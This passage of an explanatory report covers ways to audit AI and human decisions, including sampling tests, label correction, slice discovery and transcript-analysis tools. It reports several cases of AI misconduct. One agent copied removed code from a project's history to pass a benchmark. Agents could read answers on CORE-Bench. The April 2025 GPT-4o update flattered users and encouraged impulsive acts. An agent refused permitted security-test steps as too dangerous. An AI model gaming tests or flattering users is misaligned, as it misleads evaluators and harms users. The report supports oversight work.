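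Asking several models and sending their disagreements to an expert does not fully solve this. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a more elaborate version, which sends a case to an expert if equally accurate models disagree about it or if small changes to the input alter their answers. It let through substantially fewer errors than a check based on a single model, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. But Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that several models can agree on a wrong answer. This would probably happen with models trained on the same photographs of modern houses.

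Confidence can still help if the insurer uses it only to define strata. The insurer can check many of the low-confidence claims and a smaller random sample of the high-confidence ones, then weight the results as before. Choi and colleagues point out that this works even when the confidence figures are badly wrong, because the estimate relies on random selection within each stratum.

The same reasoning applies to handlers' decisions. An insurer that re-examines only the outputs its handlers overrode will miss the errors they didn't notice, so it also has to sample the outputs they approved.

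### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have a standard method for sampling the documents a system set aside. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that match the other side's requests, known as responsive documents. Collections can run to millions of pages, so lawyers have used software to sort them for more than a decade. A responsive document that the software wrongly sets aside is unlikely to be found, because the side that holds it stops looking at it and the other side never receives it.

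In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents that were set aside (the null set) and calculate the share that is responsive, called the elusion rate. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute in which the parties fought over emails. A special master, an outside lawyer appointed to manage the dispute, arranged an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

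The test matters more now that generative AI may decide which documents count as responsive. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a lawsuit by writers who say that a company trained language models on pirated books, the parties agreed in July 2026 on detailed rules for using generative AI in this way. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the rules set a maximum elusion rate of 3%. (ESI is electronically stored information.) According to Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast episode by a discovery lawyer, the sample must be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and take corrective measures.

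The margin of error is an indirect way to state a sample size. For a rate *q* it is about 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which is largest when *q* is 50%. At that rate, a margin of two points requires about 2,400 documents, and a margin of five points requires 385. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that stating the sample size would be clearer. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among practitioners on a sample of 2,399. At an elusion rate of 3%, a sample of that size has a margin of about 0.7 points, so it can test the limit fairly precisely.

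Even when the elusion rate is low, the AI may have missed many responsive documents. If the null set holds a million documents, 3% elusion means that it missed 30,000 responsive ones. If the AI found 270,000 others, its recall, the share of all responsive documents that it found, is 90%. If it found only 20,000, recall is 40%. Some of the documents it selected may also turn out not to be responsive, which would lower recall further. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, therefore warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents already coded as responsive and non-responsive.

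The test can also pass a system with a serious systematic error. Suppose the AI sets aside every relevant message written in Danish, and these make up 1% of the null set. The elusion rate is then 1%, well within the limit, although the other side receives none of the Danish evidence. A sample of 2,400 would contain about 24 of these messages. A reviewer who only counted them would report a pass, though anyone who read them together would probably notice that they were all in Danish.

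Courts do not always let the opposing party see a sample's result. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn's AI tool made the final decisions on responsiveness and people checked samples from each category. In June 2026 the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. That condition is hard to meet without the estimates, which are the most direct evidence of whether documents are missing. Two days later, in a case against Uber, another court in the same district ordered the company to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked as non-responsive.

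There is also no agreed pass mark. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that federal courts have seldom said what counts as a successful search. They cite an earlier case against Uber in which the court required the parties to disclose recall but set no minimum. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which makes the tool that LinkedIn used, but the court orders they cite are public.

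The insurer's null set includes the claims its system refused. Reviewers who sampled these refusals and checked them against wind speeds and the policy would find the households refused after storms of 55 to 64 miles per hour. To find payments that were too low, they would need a second sample from claims the system paid and the handlers approved.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few expert ones

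An insurer might use a second AI to check every claim. This costs little, but checking more claims will not remove a systematic error in the second AI. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, uses a small set of expert labels to correct the result.

Suppose the checker marks 6% of 20,000 claims as wrongly decided. Experts then examine another 400 randomly chosen claims that the checker has also labelled. The checker marks 26 of the 400 as wrong. The experts agree with 18 of those marks, reject eight and find 20 errors that the checker missed, for a total of 38 errors. The checker's rate is therefore too low by 12 in 400, or three percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

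*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the same calculation as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/*m*) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where p̂ is the AI's overall rate, *m* is the number of expert-labelled cases, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the AI's and the expert's labels for case *j*, with 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average however biased the AI is, because the same bias appears in both terms and cancels out.

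The experts could also have ignored the checker and reported their own 38 in 400, or 9.5%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the experts alone, so this checker adds little precision. With a more accurate checker that disagreed with the experts on eight claims instead of 28, the standard error would have been about 0.7 points. The experts would have had to examine about 1,600 claims to match that without the checker.

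A refinement multiplies the AI's labels by a weight between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight the AI's labels do not make it less precise. But choosing the weight from a few labels adds uncertainty, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that in practice the improvement is often small or negligible. An organisation can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate beforehand how many expert labels it needs.

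Using an AI judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed, even if it usually agrees with the experts. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers and corrected the results with a related method, which estimates how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers. Even under idealised conditions, only six of the 56 pairings on the text questions needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly, and none did on the questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet this pairing would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

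As with reference cases, the insurer must keep the experts' 400 claims separate from any it used to build or tune the checker. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the confidence interval will otherwise be too narrow.

Design-based supervised learning extends the correction to comparisons, such as how the error rate changes with the age of a house. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for social scientists who use AI to label texts. They showed in a simulation that high accuracy alone is not enough. When the AI labels were 90% accurate, a 95% confidence interval for such a relationship contained the true value only 40% of the time.

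Their method first predicts the right label for every case, using the AI's label and other known features. For a case that an expert has labelled, it then adds the prediction's error divided by π, the probability that the expert would receive that case. Suppose π is 2%, the prediction is a 10% chance of a wrong decision, and the expert finds that the decision was wrong. The adjusted value is 0.1 + 0.9/0.02 = 45.1. It is this large because the expert had only a 2% chance of seeing the claim, and otherwise the value would have remained 0.1. The average over the two possibilities is 0.02 × 45.1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 1, the correct value for a wrong decision.

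The insurer can set π higher for old houses than for modern ones, as long as it records the selection probabilities and none is zero. The method fails if handlers pick the claims that look suspicious, because nobody then knows those probabilities. It also fails if the experts never receive claims that the system approved with high confidence. The insurer can gain some precision by keeping the AI's probabilities instead of only its final label, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues.

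### When the expert labels are wrong

Both methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, examined what happens when that label is wrong. They simulated 50,000 cases, each with an AI score, and two human coders who labelled a random 10% of them. Some cases were hard for everyone, so the coders tended to err on the same ones.

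The coders' majority label gave nearly the right overall rate, within 0.8 percentage points on average. Chew and Williams also measured how strongly a feature of the cases predicted the true label, a relationship they had set to 1. Estimates based on the AI alone, on one coder, or on the standard correction with the coders' majority label were all 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The coders' errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate but made the relationship look weaker than it was. An insurer could similarly get the overall error rate about right but badly underestimate how much worse the system treats old houses.

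Chew and Williams propose sending a random sample of the coders' cases to a more reliable adjudicator. The adjudicator's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the AI's. In their simulations, this removed the bias. When the coders' labels were informative, it also reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated cases alone. The adjudicator can spend most of the time on cases where the coders disagree, but has to spend some on cases where they agree, because otherwise nobody will find the errors the coders share.

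*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels instead of using expert ones. The method requires the labels' errors to be independent of one another, given the true label and the recorded features of each case. This requirement is not met if all the labellers misjudge lime plaster and nobody has recorded the type of plaster.

An adjudicator's bias also carries over into the final estimate, as Chew and Williams acknowledge. If the insurer's most senior handler prices lime plaster from the guide to modern materials, more labels from that handler will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

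## Searching many outputs for patterns

When nobody knows which groups to sample, reviewers have to find faults by searching the records for clusters of errors, working out what the cases in each cluster have in common, and testing that pattern on cases they didn't use in the search.

### From stored records to a tested description

Analysts can search only what the organisation has kept. For each claim, the insurer should store the inputs exactly as the system received them, the output, the date and office, the versions of the model, prompt, rules and data feeds, and the handler's decision, with a reason for any override. The exact inputs are needed because the source records can change. If the booking records load correctly the next day and overwrite the zero, an analyst will later see three hotel nights beside a payment of zero and not know why.

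The categories in the record matter too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand. A language model scored the agent's test conversations on three qualities, one of them "brand voice", and could add a free-text note about a suspected bug. It wrote such notes on 125 of 220 conversations. In 114 of them it described a fault in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and it scored 113 of those as failures of brand voice because none of the three qualities fitted. The company's automatic quality gate did not use these scores. In one batch of 100 conversations the gate flagged nothing, although people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. This is one company's account of one system, but someone who had grouped the notes by content would probably have seen the pattern.

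With good records, an analyst can compare the rates of refusals, overrides or blank fields across offices, months, groups of customers and software versions. A table of the year's overrides would bring together the 140 hotel claims that handlers corrected one at a time.

The coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. The research organisation Transluce searched the records of both models' attempts and traced the drop to time-outs, according to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was worse at the tasks themselves.

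Comparing rates works only for recorded features. The insurer's database may hold the year of construction but not the type of plaster, which appears only in the photographs. Clustering can help with unrecorded features. A model converts each photograph, claim or error note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar numbers. A program then groups the items whose numbers are close. The clusters have no names, so a person looks at examples from each one and writes a description, such as "rooms with lime plaster". A colleague should be able to use the description to pick out matching claims without knowing which ones the system got wrong. The colleague then does this with fresh claims, and the analyst compares the error rate of the matching claims with that of the others.

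Few people can do every step. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer monitors changes in the AI's performance. The officer may notice first that a rate has changed, but may need the radiologist to identify what the affected scans have in common.

### Why confirmation needs fresh data

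Suppose an analyst tests each of 200 subgroups for an unusually high error rate, and the system's true error rate is the same in all of them. At the 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so the analyst should expect about 10. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no false alarms is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

Each alarm will look convincing to anyone who reads the claims behind it, because the subgroup was flagged for containing many errors. Testing the same claims again will repeat the alarm. On fresh claims, each harmless subgroup again has only a 5% chance of failing, so ten false alarms fall to an average of 0.5. Fresh claims also give a fairer estimate of a real fault's size, because the first round tended to select subgroups that had unusually many errors by chance.

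The analyst could instead use a stricter test from the start, dividing the 5% by 200. This makes false alarms rare but misses more real faults. If a fault raises a subgroup's error rate by three standard errors, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects it 91% of the time, while the stricter test detects it only 32% of the time. Two rounds at the 5% level, with equally large samples, detect it 83% of the time. The second round requires more claims, but only from the eleven or so subgroups flagged in the first.

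The insurer can set aside a random part of its claims before anyone starts searching, or wait for next month's claims if the system has not changed. An analyst who rewrites a description after seeing the reserved claims needs new ones to test it. Testing on unseen claims is more important with clustering because, unlike a set of 200 tests, the explanations a person considered while looking at a page of photographs can't be counted.

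Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separated proposing patterns from testing them when they compared pairs of language models. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real users' prompts, had software propose differences, and tested each proposal on 500 other prompts. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it came from the predicted model. One model had extra training on risky financial advice. When harmful advice appeared in the test, it always came from that model, as proposed, but it appeared in only 3.4% of cases. An insurer also needs both figures, because a fault can be real even if it is rare, and a common pattern can predict errors poorly.

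### How Domino finds a subgroup

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding subgroups, called slices, in images and other data that lack useful labels. The paper mentions models that learned to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly from chest drains, the tubes doctors insert as treatment. Such models often fail on patients without a drain, who may be the ones still waiting for treatment. A hospital cannot compare error rates with and without drains if nobody recorded which X-rays show one.

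Domino starts with an embedding model that places pictures and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a snowy road lies close to the words "snowy road". It then fits a statistical model to the embedding *zᵢ* of each case, its correct label *yᵢ* and the AI's prediction ŷᵢ. The model assumes that each case belongs to one of several slices. Within a slice, the embeddings follow a normal distribution around a centre, and each label and each prediction has a fixed probability. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that maximise

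Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) · P(*zᵢ* | *j*) · [P(*yᵢ* | *j*) · P(ŷᵢ | *j*)]^γ,

where *j* runs over the slices. It alternates between estimating which slice each case belongs to and recalculating the properties of each slice.

The exponent γ sets how much the errors count relative to appearance. Suppose the insurer sorts invoices and estimates into "high" and "low", and a house has a high invoice and a low estimate. Based on appearance and slice size, its photograph is twice as likely to belong to slice A as to slice B, but that combination of invoice and estimate is seven times as likely in slice B as in slice A. With γ = 0, only appearance and slice size count, and the house has a one-in-three chance of belonging to B. With γ = 1, the odds in favour of B become 7 to 2, a probability of 78%. A very high γ would group all the underpriced houses together even if they looked nothing alike.

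To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its cases and subtracts the average for the most common class in the slice, leaving what sets the slice apart. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known faulty slices, built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the faults by making some kinds of cases rare in the training data, tying the right answer to an irrelevant feature, or adding wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs with a misleading correlation, like the one between drains and collapsed lungs, it did worse than a baseline that only sorted cases by their correct label and prediction.

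The method missed most of the faults the researchers knew about, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security. The method also needs the correct label for every case, so the insurer could use it only on claims with a builder's invoice.

### Whether people describe the pattern correctly

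A slice is useful only if someone can work out what it means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The students saw sets of 20 photographs in which a model had tried to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random collections of the model's errors. For each set, the students described a kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

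The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
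| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong. An organisation that acted on those descriptions without testing them further would have spent money collecting images of things the model already handled well.

The students could not have judged whether a description was correct by how many of a slice's photographs fitted it. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same rate as all the descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the errors within a group and leave out similar images that the model got right. A reviewer cannot tell from twenty mostly misjudged photographs of broccoli on pizza how the model does on such photographs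 generally. Several students asked to see more images for this reason.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. An insurer could therefore have several people write descriptions separately and test all of them. The students judged everyday objects, so claims handlers might do better with damaged houses, which they know well, or worse if the relevant feature is hard to see.

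### Tools for conversations and agent records

Chatbots and AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers now use language models to summarise and search it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that the AI company Anthropic uses on conversations with its model Claude. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and software clusters them by topic. The language model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy that an analyst can explore. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

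Clio revealed patterns that reviewers couldn't see in single conversations. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff who investigated the accounts concluded that they were working together to abuse the service. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, the team compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with another model's ratings of how worrying they were. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison can't show errors that the classifiers and the rating model share.

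In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. That figure measures how well it sorts topics, which may be quite different from how well it finds faults. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Transluce's tool Docent searches the records of AI agents, which can each run to hundreds of thousands of words or word fragments. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Docent can find broken tasks and unexpected behaviour, among other things. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across several benchmarks, people checked some of Docent's flags and agreed with 87% of 49 on one benchmark, all 31 on another and 94% of 36 on a third. They did not estimate how many faults Docent had missed, because finding those in long transcripts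 is much harder than checking flags.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did estimate this for "scanners", which are language models instructed to look for one kind of fault. They compared the scanners' flags with people's judgements of the same transcripts.

| Fault in the benchmark | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Found by at least one |
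|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| The required answer format is unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| The answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| Tools or software fail | 74% | 17% | 78% |

These figures are imprecise because the transcripts contained few confirmed faults. The 74%, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see what the scanners had reported, and may have missed faults themselves.

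The scanners also raised many false alarms. The published figures imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for failing tools was right. Some false flags arose because the scanners lacked context. For example, the benchmark CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, leaves software uninstalled on purpose, and the scanners flagged this as a fault. But the scanners also led people to real faults, such as CORE-Bench tasks in which the agent could read the answer in the code for drawing a graph without running the analysis. Mohl and colleagues recommend having people verify the flags.

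Somebody must have a fault in mind before they can write instructions for a scanner. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) try to avoid this requirement by looking for actions that are unusually common in one group of records. Their tool summarises each action an agent takes, places similar actions close together on a map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group being examined. A person then reads examples from the areas where that group stands out.

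On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, one such area belonged to MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been finding the removed code in the project's history and copying it. After the maintainers closed this loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first clear instance of a known fault. On three benchmarks, this took between one and four actions in Hodoscope's suggested order, compared with about 6, 29 and 91 in random order. The figure of six was for Commit0, and it is so low that the main difficulty there may have been recognising the fault. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it described the action as routine until they explained the problem. A person who sees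 many such actions from one model and few from the others has a reason to ask what the actions are for.

This approach depends on a difference between groups. If every office uses the same model for old houses, comparing offices will not reveal the low estimates. A search also cannot find behaviour that the collected outputs do not contain. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and neither of their methods detected this, because few prompts gave the assumption a chance to appear. Simply reading the outputs remains useful for such gaps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which people examined transcripts because the scores were unexpectedly low. They found that the agent had refused some steps as too dangerous, sometimes in words that a keyword search would have missed.

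### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company's checks had shown.

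The first were offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of tasks. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but had not made that work part of the release process.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. It judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer and by how much they use the model. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favourable test results against these vague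 concerns and released the update.

The A/B test compared two versions across many conversations, as aggregate review should, but it failed because users' approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as a new signal in training, and it believes that they favoured agreeable answers. Users' preference for such answers could therefore have made the model more flattering in training and then raised its score in the test.

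The testers came closer to finding the fault, but nobody turned their impression into a description that others could check. Someone could have written "praises bad plans more often than the old version does", given both versions 200 bad plans and counted. That description is easier to think of in hindsight, and the testers who were concerned about tone might have written a different one. Even so, testing several descriptions would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing a release.

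OpenAI also reports that it tested many of the changes separately and that each looked beneficial. It suspects that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and publishes no figures for the evaluations or the A/B test, so outsiders can't judge how strong the favourable evidence was. The insurer should compare the complete new system with the complete old one, even if each change has passed its own test.

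The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### Users who compare their experiences

Users complained that the updated model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the behaviour. Much of the discussion was public, so people could compare what the model had told them. Someone whose business plan the model calls brilliant may believe it, but has reason to doubt the praise once other people report the same enthusiasm for much worse plans.

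Policyholders can make similar comparisons. Two neighbours with the same storm damage may find that the insurer paid the full repair cost for the modern house but £400 less than the full cost for the old one. They know things the insurer has not recorded, such as the type of plaster, and they have the builders' invoices. But they can't tell from two houses whether they have found a pattern, so the insurer still has to check other claims.

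Complaints are a poor measure of how common a fault is. Suppose the system underpays 100 households in one region and 50 in another. If 5% of the first group complain and 20% of the second, the insurer receives five complaints from the first region and ten from the second, even though the second has half as many errors. People may complain less because they lack time, do not speak the language well or expect to be ignored. Press coverage can also increase complaints when the system has not changed.

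Some faults produce almost no complaints. The underdosed patients in North Staffordshire had no recognisable symptoms to report, and a person who enjoys flattery has no reason to object to it. Immediate ratings can miss such faults too. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a response encouraging them to quit their job cannot yet know how quitting will turn out.

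Complaints can also fail to reach anyone who could act on them, as happened at Exeter. The insurer should therefore store complaints with the related claims and let analysts search both together. When a complaint suggests a pattern, the analyst should draw a random sample of similar claims. The sample should include households that never complained, because an owner who received £400 too little for lime plaster may have assumed that the builder was expensive.

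## Making a second check independent

When reviewers miss an error, organisations often add another reviewer. At the insurer, a supervisor might recheck every claim a handler has approved. The supervisor helps only by catching errors the handler missed, so the value of the second check depends on how often both people miss the same errors.

### How dependence weakens a second check

Suppose the handler misses 10% of faulty claims and the supervisor, working alone, would also miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faulty claims get past both. Swain and Guttmann (1980) call this degree of independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual" in their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The handbook sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which analysts use to estimate how human error affects the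 safety of nuclear plants.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the supervisor misses a fault the handler has already missed. In these formulas, *k* is the chance that the supervisor would miss a fault when working independently. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas from the handbook's 1983 edition.

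| Dependence | Chance that the supervisor misses what the handler missed | That chance if *k* is 10% | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, even a perfectly skilled supervisor would catch only half of what the handler missed, because (1 + *k*)/2 never falls below one half. Training that cut the supervisor's own miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the share of faults that both miss from 5.5% to 5.05%. Lowering the dependence from high to low would cut it to 1.45% without any training.

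The exact percentages deserve little trust. Yang and Park point out that the handbook documented no basis for its levels and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park rewrite all five formulas as *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence, and estimate *a* from student operators' errors on a nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on at most 16 students and one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so these figures can't be applied directly to one person checking another.

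An insurer could estimate *a* for its own reviewers with planted faults. Suppose handlers miss 50 of the planted faults and supervisors then miss 32 of those 50, although supervisors working alone miss 10% of all planted faults. Then

*a* = (32 − 50 × 0.1)/(50 × 0.9) = 60%.

The supervisors may have trusted the handlers' approvals, or the 50 faults may have been hard to see. To find out, the insurer could give the same 50 claims to other supervisors without showing them the approvals. If they miss about five, the approvals caused most of the dependence, and hiding the approvals will help a lot. If they miss 30, hiding the approvals will achieve little, and the supervisors need different evidence.

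Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence when two tasks are close together in time or place, and when the people doing them have similar status, training and responsibilities. They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A person who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes the check less dependent. A tax firm that works from its customer's false but believable list of expenses cannot detect the falsehood. A newer model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, focuses on how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

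### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) reports that Westbrook and colleagues (2021) found over 90% compliance with mandatory double checking, but independent checks in only 1% of administrations. A nurse who says "this should be 5 ml, can you check it?" has told the second nurse what to expect. A hospital that audits only for two signatures would record this as a successful double check.

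These figures cover how nurses checked, not how many errors the checks caught. Nurses made so few independent checks that observing a ward can hardly show how well such checks would work. The obstacles are partly practical. According to Human Reliability, intensive-care nurses in focus groups run by Milic and colleagues mentioned a ward layout that made it hard to find a second checker, limitations of the computer system, workload, and complacency about a routine task.

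Adding a reviewer can also make each one less careful, because they know a colleague shares responsibility for the check. This can cancel out the gain from having two people. The insurer should therefore separately measure what each reviewer finds.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested independence more directly than hospitals have. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer compares the outputs and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them should rarely be wrong at once.

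In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student wrote a program that determined from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, extensively tested program.

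Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so using separate institutions didn't prevent shared faults. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

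About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and ordinary tests may mostly remove faults found in only one program. If the second explanation is right, a checking process can reduce the total number of errors while making a larger share of the remaining ones systematic.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a later paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, makes the more general objection that experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

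*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a repeat of the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combining 23 models with three programming languages gave 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

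Changing the tool or the language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Angles also caused errors, as they had forty years earlier when students made a mistake with cosines.

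Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that several versions are worth having. They formed every possible group of three programs and used each group's majority output. Single programs failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single programs' failures, but in a group of three, the other two could outvote it if they did not share its errors. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. Voting evidently removed the faults peculiar to one program but left a fault that many programs shared.

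An organisation can also treat disagreement between two systems as a warning instead of settling it by a vote. Knight and Leveson mention an Airbus A310 slat and flap control system that disconnected when its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount. The insurer could similarly send every disagreement between two claims systems to a person, though this would miss any error that both systems share, such as an incorrect threshold of 65.

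### Choosing an AI reviewer

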